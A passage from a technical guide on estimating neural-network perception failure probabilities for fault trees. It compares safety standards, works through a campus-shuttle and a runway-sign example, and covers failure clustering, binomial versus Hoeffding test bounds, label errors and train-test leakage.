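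Their example also shows how easily the numbers in such a procedure can become disconnected from one another. They require the perception software to classify its location correctly at least 99 percent of the time and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The software must also compute its confidence that it is in the right area at least five times per second. If each computation counts as a classification, ten hours contain 180,000 of them, and 99 percent accuracy would permit 1,800 errors. The two limits are compatible only if they count different things, such as single outputs and lasting misjudgements. The overall target in the example is at most 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre. At 100 kilometres per hour, one false classification in ten hours is 10⁻³ per kilometre, so other safeguards would have to prevent harm in 999 cases out of 1,000. Abbaspour and colleagues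 present the requirements as a proof of concept, but a real safety analysis would need to account for this thousandfold reduction.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 and now lists it as due for revision. It covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it may not apply to a one-off campus shuttle.

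The specification covers three sources of unsafe behaviour in AI components. They would look like this in the shuttle:

- **Random hardware errors:** a memory chip ages and corrupts one of the stored weights.
- **Systematic errors:** a programmer swaps the red and blue values of every pixel in the software that prepares the images.
- **Output insufficiencies:** the hardware and software work as designed, but the network does not recognise the woman behind the umbrella.

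The distinction affects how an analyst builds the tree. A value of N from tests on a healthy computer covers output insufficiencies and any systematic errors present during the tests, but not a chip failure two years later. That failure needs its own basic event, with a probability from hardware data, and an OR gate to combine it with N. If the analyst also includes the same hardware failures in N, the tree counts them twice.

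ISO states that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Developers instead have to construct an assurance argument, a reasoned case backed by evidence that the AI component in their own project is safe enough. The chapter on these arguments includes Clause 8.6, "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments", which is about one page long. A measured error rate can therefore serve as evidence, but the specification sets no threshold for an acceptable rate.

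Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. A vehicle uses a camera and a neural network to detect stop signs. The requirements follow in steps:

1. A vehicle-level safety analysis determines how many missed stop signs are permissible per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers use the expected number of stop signs over that distance to derive a permissible probability of missing any one sign.
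3. They consider the frame rate, the speed of the vehicle and its worst-case braking. From these they conclude that the network must detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
4. They translate this requirement, together with limits on false detections and on errors in position, into a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

The second step produces a number that can be used in a fault tree. To take invented figures, if one miss is permissible per 1,000 miles and there are 500 signs in that distance, the permissible probability of a miss is 0.002 per sign. Hawkins gives no such figures, so readers cannot check whether 95 percent of frames is strict enough. That depends heavily on how errors cluster. If a sign appears in ten frames and the errors are independent, a network that misses 5 percent of frames misses the sign in all ten with a probability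 of about 10⁻¹³. If the same dirt or glare affects every frame, the network may miss one sign in twenty in all ten frames.

Mean average precision is even less like a failure probability. It combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of predicted positions into one score, so two networks with the same score can miss different numbers of signs. Hawkins points out that developers have to justify how the threshold satisfies the original safety requirements. An analyst who receives only the score should ask for the number of missed signs.

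The test data in the example also differ from ordinary driving. The development images come from German roads, although the vehicle is meant for British ones, so the team removes signs that Britain does not use. It also balances the number of training examples of each sign and adds artificial fog, glare and rain. For verification, other people prepare a separate dataset with extra images of extreme conditions. These steps help expose weaknesses, but the error rate on such images must be corrected for how often each condition occurs before it can be used as the pfd.

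### Autonomous products under UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. The developer has to justify the chosen level of safety in a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether claims in the safety case still hold.

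For the shuttle, one claim could be that the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in a thousand. The operator could record each time the laser scanner stops the shuttle for a pedestrian the detector missed. If these stops became too frequent, the claim would fail and the operator would have to act. With B at 10⁻² and independent of N, this method would overlook about 1 percent of the misses, or more if rain affected both devices. The value of N then comes from the developer's own safety case, and UL 4600 requires the developer to keep checking it.

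### Aviation

Aviation rules for large aeroplanes limit the probability of dangerous conditions according to their consequences. The usual limits per flight hour are about 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic conditions, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. Engineers use hardware failure rates to show that a design meets these limits. Software has a development assurance level instead of a failure rate, from A (the strictest) to E.

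EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, starts from this practice in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. For conventional digital systems, a probabilistic assessment usually counts only the reliability of the input data and of the hardware that runs the program. For machine learning, EASA adds that an applicant who needs a quantitative safety assessment should use measurements of the network's performance to make a conservative estimate of the probability of each of its failure modes. Pai's basic event for the runway-sign detector has the same purpose.

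EASA proposes a sequence for obtaining this estimate, which the shuttle's developers could follow with invented figures:

1. Define the network's inputs and outputs, and the failure mode. For the shuttle, this is a pedestrian missed throughout an encounter.
2. Choose a measurement that reflects the hazard. An overall accuracy that counts false alarms together with misses would not do.
3. Measure the error on the data used to build the network, called the in-sample error. Suppose it is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter.
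4. Find an upper bound on the generalisation gap, which is the amount by which the error on new data exceeds the in-sample error. Suppose the bound is 5 × 10⁻⁴.
5. Add the two. The estimate for new data is then at most 9 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter.
6. Work out how later processing changes the result, for example by combining several images.
7. Look for conditions in which errors cluster, and limit the use of the system or add safeguards there.

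If the bound on the gap is too large to be useful, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system's design. Such bounds hold for almost all datasets, and they limit only the average error. On the rainy campus, the pfd was 5 × 10⁻³, although the average from dry conditions was 10⁻³. The search for clusters in the last step is therefore as important to the tree as the bound.

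EASA treats uncertainty from noise and faulty labels separately from gaps in the training data. Developers have to account for the noise without compromising safety, and they address the gaps through the learning process, for example by adding suitable data. The calculated performance applies only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the component is meant to work. The aircraft needs a monitor to detect when inputs fall outside the ODD, which is much harder for camera images than for a few sensor readings. For one solution, a program that recognises images unlike those the network was built for, EASA refers to its 2020 report with the company Daedalean. A second joint report, CoDANN II (2021), extended that work to the safety assessment of systems containing neural networks.

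EASA also expects applicants to check that supposedly independent components have uncorrelated errors before taking credit for redundancy. Two copies of the shuttle's detector would fail this check, so squaring N to get 10⁻⁶ would be wrong.

Even when the estimated failure probability is low, EASA will at first accept a learned component only if it contains no items at assurance levels A or B. Engineers normally assign these levels where an error could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous condition. Applicants may not lower the level of an item inside the component to get round this restriction. EASA cites limited experience with the guidance and the lack of accepted methods for some of the hardest objectives. In a footnote, it also acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further study.

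Engineers outside the agency had the same doubts. In August 2023 a post to the safety engineers' mailing list, *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, described a document that its drafters were trying to align with EASA's guidance while discussing whether a machine learning model has failure modes and failure rates at all. EASA also funded a research project, MLEAP, to improve the methods. According to EASA (2026), the project addressed the generalisation and robustness of models and the completeness and representativeness of data. Issue 02 had named it as likely to refine the estimate from the generalisation gap.

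The Concept Paper is guidance and not yet law. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that the proposal initially limits how critical the AI system may be and excludes systems that continue to learn in service.

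EASA gave the public three months to comment on the first proposal. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Issue 02 covers only systems that assist people or work with them, so an aircraft equivalent of the driverless shuttle would fall outside it.

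The industry's own recommended practice, ARP6983/ED-324, comes from a joint working group of SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards. The group was already working on it when EASA published Issue 02. Before relying on it, an applicant should confirm that the regulator has accepted the relevant edition as a means of compliance.

### Using the standards in a fault tree

| Document | Where it has numerical targets | Main basis for software or AI | Failure probability for a learned component |
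|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Safety functions, by SIL | Development techniques graded by SIL | Optional, through Annex D |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Random hardware failures, by ASIL | Development process graded by ASIL | Not part of the hardware target |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Wherever the developer sets them | Analysis and validation of driving situations | Useful if the acceptance criterion is quantitative |
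| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | No universal target for residual risk | Assurance argument for the project | Possible evidence in the argument |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Wherever the developer sets them | Safety case | Possible performance indicator |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (2024) | Dangerous conditions of the aircraft | Learning assurance | Expected if the safety assessment is quantitative |

An analyst working under IEC 61508 should keep N out of the hardware calculation and state separately what supports its value. If that support comes from Annex D, the analyst should document in the file how the test inputs were drawn and how the testers would have noticed a failure. Good development practice alone does not justify entering the upper limit of a SIL band as N.

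For a road vehicle, the analyst can use the same tree for two calculations. The first includes only random hardware failures, and the analyst compares the result with the ISO 26262 target. The second also includes N, and the analyst compares the result with the acceptance criterion the developer chose under ISO 21448. In the shuttle, the cut set of N and B contributes 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. The ASIL D target of 10⁻⁸ per hour does not apply to this figure, because it covers only random hardware failures. If the developer has set no quantitative criterion, the analyst can calculate the risk but cannot say whether it is acceptable. The assurance argument under ISO/PAS 8800 then has to explain why the remaining risk is reasonable.

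Under UL 4600, the analyst and the operator should agree on the threshold for N, and on what happens if the shuttle exceeds it, before the shuttle enters service. If they waited until after the first month's results, they could too easily fit the threshold to those results.

In aviation, EASA will not initially accept a learned component that would need assurance level A or B, however low the estimate of N. The designer then has to change the architecture so that a conventional system performs the critical function. At lower levels, the analyst should enter the estimate, including its margin, and list the conditions under which it holds.

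## Defining the failure event and its unit of exposure

Whichever standard applies, the engineer has to decide what counts as a failure before counting any. An image detector makes many kinds of error, most of which never endanger anyone, so the definition of a basic event has to specify which outputs count as failures, in which situations, and the unit of use against which they are counted. Different choices can change the failure probability by a factor of thousands for the same network.

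### Errors that matter for the hazard

The definition of the failure event follows from the top event. Suppose the campus shuttle travels at 5 metres per second, takes five images per second, can detect people up to 36 metres away and needs 6 metres to stop. A pedestrian who stands on the path throughout the approach then appears in 30 images while the shuttle can still stop in time. N becomes the probability that the detector fails to trigger the brakes before the shuttle is 6 metres from a pedestrian on its path.

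| What happens | Counts towards N? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the pedestrian in ten images and triggers the brakes at 26 metres | No | The shuttle stops in time |
| The detector first recognises the pedestrian at 4 metres | Yes | The shuttle can no longer stop in time |
| The detector misses a person on a balcony | No | The person is not on the path |
| The detector triggers the brakes for a litter bin | No | This false alarm belongs under a different top event |
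| A person steps out from behind a van at 4 metres | No | No detector could have helped, so the case needs its own basic event |

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a similar example of a car stopped on the road ahead. The network passes its detections to a tracker, a program that remembers where objects were in earlier images. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. An analyst could count single misses, lost tracks or runs of fourteen misses, and each would give a different probability. The study classes any miss inside a defined region of interest as hazardous. That definition may suit a monitor, which should react early, but it would greatly overstate the probability of a crash.

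The software that processes a network's outputs can hide misses or prolong them. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video, uses the term "detector flicker" for a brief miss of an object that is still visible, for example because of motion blur or a change of light. The system retains a recent confident detection for up to two consecutive missed images. Without this rule, the software could delete the object after a single miss and might then need several new detections before reporting it again. Engineers should therefore define the failure at the signal that reaches the brakes, and test the network together with its tracking software.

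### Misses and false alarms

A false alarm can also hurt people. If the shuttle brakes hard for a litter bin, a standing passenger may fall. The top event is then "the shuttle brakes hard without cause". This event involves no encounter with a pedestrian, so its probability needs a different unit, such as false alarms per hour of driving.

The two rates are still linked through the detector's threshold. Lowering it makes the detector find more pedestrians but also mistake more litter bins for pedestrians. *TRIM* (2026) shows how steep this tradeoff can be for a monitor that uses an object detector's internal signals to detect its errors. With the threshold set to catch half of the errors, the strongest version of the monitor had a false alarm rate of 24 percent. That rate rose to 64 percent when the threshold was set to catch 90 percent of errors, and to 76 percent at 95 percent. At 99 percent,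 every version had a false alarm rate above 90 percent.

A value of N is therefore valid only for the threshold at which engineers measured it. If a technician raises the threshold because passengers complain about sudden stops, N goes up even though the network's weights have not changed. The analyst should record the threshold next to N and treat a change to it as a change to the detector.

### Converting between units

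An hourly rate is the pfd multiplied by the number of demands per hour, and the same multiplication works for other units. With the shuttle's 20 encounters an hour, journeys of 15 minutes and ten hours of service a day, an N of 10⁻³ gives these figures:

| Unit | Encounters | Expected misses by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter | 1 | 0.001 |
| Journey | 5 | 0.005 |
| Hour | 20 | 0.02 |
| Day | 200 | 0.2 |

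These expected numbers hold even if misses cluster, because expected values add whether or not the encounters are independent. The chance of at least one miss per day, however, depends on clustering. It is 18 percent if encounters are independent. If misses always came in groups of ten, for instance because a low sun blinded the camera for half an hour, it would be about 2 percent, and the expected number per day would still be 0.2.

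All inputs to an AND gate should be probabilities for the same encounter, and the analyst should multiply them before converting the result to an hourly rate. In the shuttle's tree, N × B is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Converting each value first gives 0.02 and 0.2 per hour, whose product is 0.004. That product is 20 times too high, and its unit, "per hour squared", has no meaning here.

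Hardware data usually need the opposite conversion. If the brake supplier quotes 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, dividing by 20 gives H = 10⁻⁶ per encounter in the tree. This assumes that each brake fault affects only one encounter before someone notices it. If the shuttle typically had ten encounters with a faulty brake, H would be 10⁻⁵.

No such factor connects images with encounters, because the relation depends on whether the misses fall in the same encounters.

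### A worked example from aviation

The runway-sign detector that Pai analyzes is part of an aircraft emergency braking system. It warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches an area behind a No Entry sign. The pilots are the main safeguard because they also look out for the signs. The safety assessment therefore rates a failure of the warning as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

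The original assessment, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), treated a missing warning in its fault tree as a loss of the warning function. Pai corrects this by pointing out that a warning can also be missing while all the equipment is available and running, a distinction that matters for any failure definition. A detector that misses a sign is such a case, so Pai places it under "malfunction".

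The original tree allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. The assessment halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because an average flight passes two signs. Pai describes the result as a limit per flight or per taxi operation, but the calculation that follows is for a single sign. The figures are consistent if the limit applies to each sign, since two signs at 2 × 10⁻⁴ make 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. If it applied to the whole flight, as Pai writes, it would permit only 10⁻⁴ per sign.

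The detector examines twelve images of each sign. An image is a hit if the network draws the correct box around the sign and gives it the correct label, and anything else is a miss. The system confirms the sign if there are at least six hits, in any order, so seven misses are enough for a failure. If every image has the same miss probability p and the images are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

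P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are misses. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.59, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the terms for eight to twelve misses brings the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. The total reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

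The tolerable miss probability depends strongly on how many hits the system needs. Pai's graph readings range from about 0.087 for seven hits to 0.177 for five. (Solving the formula gives slightly lower values, 0.083 and 0.172.) Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five hits and a miss probability of up to 0.19, a choice Pai considers weakly justified. The binomial formula gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for that choice, twice the limit. Requiring fewer hits also makes it easier to confirm a sign that is not there. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

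Pai also derives a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for the twelve images, the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. Three misses exceed it. A network with a miss rate of exactly one image in ten would exceed the ratio at about 11 percent of signs, even if the images were independent, and would still confirm nearly all of those signs. The ratio may be useful as an early warning, but an analyst who used it to define failure would enter 0.11 in the tree instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

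### When images fail together

Twelve images of the same sign are unlikely to be independent. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres at a speed of 15.4 metres per second. The pilot's reaction time of three seconds takes up 46 metres and braking another 20, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. If all twelve images must fit into that time, they are about a tenth of a second apart, so a patch of glare on the sign in one image will probably still be there in the next.

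In each of the following cases, the network misses exactly 10 percent of images:

| How the misses are distributed | Probability of not confirming a sign |
|---|---|
| Images fail independently | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| At 1 percent of signs every image fails, and at the rest images fail independently | 10⁻² |
| All twelve images of a sign fail together or succeed together | 10⁻¹ |

The highest probability is about 2,000 times the lowest, and only the lowest meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the other misses are independent, the share of signs that the network misses throughout must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or one sign in 6,700, to meet the limit. A test that reports only the percentage of missed images cannot distinguish between these cases.

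Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, so the independence assumption is not met, but argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements. Engineers have to verify those requirements with realistic, correlated image sequences and may not rely on the binomial formula.

This defence works for the limit per sign, which is one of Pai's requirements. A test on real sequences would show whether the system fails to confirm more than two signs in 10,000, however the misses are distributed. The defence does not work for the requirement of 0.1 per image. Pai argues that the requirements meet the safety target by construction and represent the tolerable worst case, because random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. But a network can meet the requirement per image and still fail on every image of one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit per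 sign. A supplier could deliver such a network without breaking a contract that contained only the requirement per image. The value of 0.1 is useful for choosing a network and a number of hits, but acceptance of the system should depend on the limit per sign.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, observed that successive software failures can easily be dependent and that much of the software reliability literature had not seriously addressed this.

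### Why failures cluster

Bishop studied how failures cluster in two nuclear reactor shutdown programs. The programs contained 30 known defects, each affecting a "blob" of neighbouring inputs. When Bishop chose each input at random from the whole range, the intervals between failures matched a constant failure probability. Bishop then changed the inputs by only a small random step between runs, as real temperature or pressure measurements would change. The average share of failed runs was nearly the same, but the failures came in bursts with long gaps between them.

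Just after a failure, the input is still close to the region that caused it, so another failure is likely. Each further success makes it more probable that the input has moved away, so the chance of failure falls until the input has had time to move across its whole range. The probability of a gap of exactly n successful runs between failures was roughly proportional to n⁻ᵏ, with k between 1.2 and 1.8. Very long gaps are much more common under this law than under a constant failure probability.

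In one of Bishop's simulations, the failure region took up 10 percent of the input range and the inputs changed by at most 3 percent per run. With independent inputs, an average of nine successes would separate failures. In the simulation, the average streak of successes was over 100. After 100 runs without failure, the expected number of further successes was more than 1,000, and it eventually rose above 5,000. If the overall share of failures stayed near 10 percent, failures must have come in bursts averaging at least eleven runs.

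An hourly rate can still be right as a long-term average in such a case, but it predicts the next hour poorly. Bishop notes that failures become more likely when conditions change quickly, such as when a pilot aborts a landing. Similarly, a long quiet period on an empty campus is weak evidence about the first minutes after lectures end.

How long a burst lasts depends on the step size relative to the width of the failure region. If a step is wider than the region, the input can jump across it, and a failure lasts for a single run. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the second joint report by EASA and Daedalean, makes a similar distinction for neural networks. An error may be an isolated point where changing one pixel would restore the correct output, in which case the next image is no more likely than usual to fail. If the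 network is working in a region where training data is sparse or the task is harder, the next image is more likely to fail too. The report also notes that common tracking methods assume errors are uncorrelated over time, so clustered errors can make tracking software less effective at compensating for misses.

Bishop's evidence comes from two fairly simple conventional programs, and many of the defects were large ones that developers had already found. Neural networks may have many more isolated errors. Judging by the shuttle's figures, though, isolated errors probably contribute almost nothing to N. One detection triggers the brakes, so the detector misses a pedestrian who is visible throughout only if it fails to recognise them in all 30 images. If images failed independently, even a detector that missed half of them would miss such a person in only about one encounter in a billion. Under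 the same assumption, it would have to miss 79 percent of images to reach an N of 10⁻³. If a good detector has that value of N, almost all of it must come from conditions that last, such as an umbrella or a low sun.

Taking more images per second does not solve this problem. Doubling the frame rate halves the change between successive images, so a burst of misses lasts as long but contains about twice as many images. *TRIM* provides some indirect evidence that successive images share much of their information. At a setting that caught 95 percent of errors, giving its monitor eight images instead of one lowered the false alarm rate only from 83 to 77 percent. Eight independent images should have helped far more, although the monitor's design may also have limited the gain.

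### Measuring whole encounters

Engineers can avoid assumptions about correlation between images by recording one result per encounter. For the shuttle, they could proceed as follows:

1. Write down when an encounter begins and ends. It could begin when a person on the path comes within 36 metres and end when the shuttle either brakes or comes within 6 metres.
2. Play each recorded encounter in its original order through the network, the tracking software and the brake logic.
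3. Record one success or one failure, however many images the encounter contains.
4. Mark encounters that share a likely cause of failure, such as the same person crossing five times in the same coat. These are not five independent trials.

Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, define statistical testing as testing with randomly produced cases that have the same probabilities as in actual use. On the campus, the random selection has to pick whole encounters, because drawing single images at random from many encounters would destroy the sequences that N depends on.

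The longest gap in detection is also worth recording. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on small-object detection, reports the longest run of consecutive misses for each object as a share of the time the object was present. For braking, engineers should also record the gap in seconds or metres, because a gap of 20 percent is harmless in a long approach but may use up all the available time if someone steps out 8 metres ahead.

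This method needs far more recordings than a test on images. A few hundred independent images are enough for a rough estimate of a miss probability near 0.1. To support an N of 10⁻³ with 99 percent confidence, the engineers need 4,600 independent encounters without a failure, which takes 230 hours of service. At 30 images per encounter, they would collect 138,000 images but obtain only 4,600 results. The same confidence in Pai's limit would take about 23,000 signs, or 11,500 flights with two signs each. The engineers also need a second sensor or a person watching the recordings to find the pedestrians that the detector never reported.

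Tests on single images remain useful during development, when engineers compare many networks and can reject the weak ones with little effort. Testing a modest number of complete sequences can also reveal whether misses cluster. If a sign detector missed 10 percent of images independently, a sample of 1,000 signs would contain on average only 0.05 signs with seven or more misses. Finding even two would be strong evidence that the misses are not independent, in which case engineers cannot calculate the failure probability per sign from the miss rate per image.

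## Estimating the value from held-out test error

Engineers can estimate the failure probability N from the held-out test error, which here is the share of recorded encounters in which the frozen detector misses the pedestrian. This share is rarely the right number to enter in the tree, because a short test may contain no misses by luck, and flaws in the test data can distort the share by more than N itself.

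### Counting misses and reporting a bound

For the shuttle, the procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the network, its threshold, the tracking software and the definition of a miss.
2. Choose the number of encounters, n, and the confidence level.
3. Draw n independent encounters at random from the shuttle's actual service.
4. Run the detector on them once and count the misses, k.
5. Report the observed share k/n together with an upper confidence bound.

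The exact binomial bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of only 5 percent:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, for i from 0 to k.

Three misses in 3,000 encounters give an observed share of 10⁻³, but the upper bound is about 2.6 × 10⁻³. If there are no misses, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Setting p = 10⁻³ gives n = 2,995, so that many encounters without a miss support a pfd below 10⁻³ at 95 percent confidence. The shuttle would need 150 hours of service, or 15 days, to collect them. Dividing 3 by the number of encounters without a miss gives nearly the same bound.

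With one miss, the engineers need about 4,740 encounters to support the same claim, and with two about 6,300. They have to decide in advance how many misses to allow. If they plan for 2,995 encounters but extend the test to 4,740 after seeing one miss, a detector with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

The 95 percent confidence level means that if the pfd were 10⁻³ or higher, at most one such test in twenty would end without a miss. It does not mean that the pfd has a 95 percent probability of being below 10⁻³, because that probability would also depend on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

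### Why the Hoeffding bound needs so many samples

Machine learning researchers often use a more general result, Hoeffding's inequality. It holds for independent measurements between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution, and leads to the sample size

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true average, and δ is an upper limit on the probability of exceeding it. Pai applies the formula to the runway-sign detector, which may miss at most 12.4 percent of images in use and 10 percent in the test. Half the difference between these limits gives ε = 0.012. With δ = 0.001, the formula requires at least 26,393 independent samples. Taking only one image of each sign, to keep the samples independent, requires about 13,200 flights.

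Pai calls this number a pessimistic worst case and suggests approximating the binomial distribution with a normal one. At a miss rate near 10 percent, the approximation gives a required sample size of about 6,800 for the same ε and δ.

Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding because it has to hold even for results as unpredictable as coin tosses. The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin but only about 0.001 for a detector with a pfd of 10⁻³, yet the formula is the same for both. The tolerance ε also has to shrink with the claimed pfd, since a measured failure share of zero with a tolerance of 0.012 only shows that the pfd is below 0.012. The table therefore sets ε equal to the claimed pfd, and it uses 95 percent confidence throughout.

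| Claimed pfd | Encounters without a miss, exact binomial | Encounters, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 18,445 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 1.8 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 184 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 18 billion |

Claiming a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many encounters with the binomial bound and a hundred times as many with Hoeffding's. At 200 encounters a day, the shuttle would need 25 years to support a claim of 10⁻³ with Hoeffding's bound. Even with the binomial bound, one shuttle would need four years without a miss to support 10⁻⁵.

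All these numbers are valid only if the test counts the right failures in the right encounters, with correct labels. The remaining difficulty is in meeting these conditions.

### Average accuracy

If 100 of 10,000 test images contain a pedestrian, a network that misses 50 of them and makes no other errors is 99.5 percent accurate, but its miss rate on images with pedestrians is 50 percent. Accuracy counts all errors equally. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that the loss functions used in training usually do too, so a missed pedestrian counts the same as a needless stop.

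An average can also hide a high error rate on a rare kind of input. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and marked those with unusual properties. The classifier EffNetV2 was wrong on 11 percent of the images with a single label, but on 21 percent of the 410 of these that showed a toy, a drawing or another imitation of the object. Because there were so few of these imitations, halving the error rate on them would have lowered the overall error rate by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

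The analyst can find such problems by asking for the number of misses per pedestrian encounter, both overall and for each condition that might matter.

### Near-duplicates

Repeated encounters make a test look larger than it is. If 3,000 encounters consist of 300 groups of ten near-identical ones, only about 300 count as independent, and a test with no misses supports a pfd of 10⁻² rather than 10⁻³.

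Copies shared between the training and test data cause a different problem, because the network may have memorised the answers. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found shared images in every dataset it examined, with identical images mostly below 3 percent and near-identical ones up to 7 percent. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) checked 128 standard time-series datasets and found that the test data were not independent of the training data in 41 of them. In one of those 41, 67 of the 180 test series were exact copies of training series.

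Removing duplicates usually lowers the measured accuracy, but it also leaves less training data, which can also lower accuracy. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) separates the two effects for networks that classify malicious programs displayed as images. The researchers kept the test set fixed, removed every near-copy of a test image from the training pool, and then trained networks with and without the duplicates among the remaining images. Adding those duplicates did not restore the original accuracy, so the drop came from removing the copies of test images, not from the smaller training set.

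A few test encounters that duplicate training data have little effect on a fault tree. If the detector never fails on the copied 7 percent and the rest are typical, a pfd of 10⁻³ appears as 9.3 × 10⁻⁴. Splitting video at random distorts the estimate far more. An engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) had pooled the images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70 percent to training and 30 percent to validation. Nearly every validation image can then have a neighbour from the same scene in the training data. Engineers can detect the problem by comparing the error on test encounters that have a near-copy in the training data with the error on the others. They should split the recordings by day, place and person before extracting any images to avoid it.

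### Wrong and missing labels

If one label in a hundred is wrong, a perfect detector appears to fail in one case out of a hundred. Label errors can therefore set a floor under the measured error, and the better the network, the larger their share of its apparent failures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect with 66 classifiers and the new ImageNet labels:

| ImageNet validation images | Share with a wrong original label |
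|---|---|
| All images | 11.1% |
| Images that one ordinary network got wrong | 28% |
| Images that all 66 networks got wrong | 61% |

Even careful people disagree about the correct label. Guo also used an older relabelling of the same images, and the two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 percent of them. Labels for pedestrians should be more reliable, because ImageNet's classes include snake species that only experts can tell apart, but even a small share of wrong labels matters when the claimed failure probability is 10⁻³.

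Measured error can fall below this floor, because a network can learn the labellers' mistakes. Volkov and colleagues' figures imply that about a third of the apparent errors of EVA-02, the most accurate network they tested, were correct answers. Its accuracy still stayed at about 91 percent under the new labels, because other answers had been marked correct only for matching a wrong label and now counted as errors. Unchanged accuracy after relabelling therefore doesn't show that the original labels were good.

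For a detector, objects without any label are more dangerous. If both the labeller and the detector overlook a pedestrian, the test does not count a miss, and the estimate of N comes out too low. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had several people search the images of four well-known datasets for objects, and at least eleven people judge each find. Experts then checked several hundred images from each dataset. In the street-scene datasets Cityscapes and KITTI, the original labels missed 11.1 percent and 41.5 percent of the visible objects, though the KITTI figure includes areas that the original labellers had deliberately left out. Many of the missing objects were small or partly hidden. But even among objects at least 40 pixels high that people clearly recognised, the new labels added 3.6 percent to Cityscapes and 2.4 percent to KITTI.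 Both figures are more than 20 times an N of 10⁻³.

Changing the labels also changed the detectors' scores. On KITTI, YOLOv8-L's average precision fell from 74.7 to 26.7 percent, while on Cityscapes it rose from 38.1 to 44.4 percent. The ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same, which may be enough for a developer choosing between them, but a fault tree's result depends on the absolute values.

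Engineers often re-examine only the misses a test reports. This can only lower the estimate, because it can remove false misses but can't reveal any the test overlooked. They should also check a random sample of recordings in which the test found no miss, preferably with a second sensor. The zero-failure rule applies here too, so they would have to check 2,995 encounters without finding an overlooked miss to show, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand contains one.

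### Repeated use and tuned thresholds

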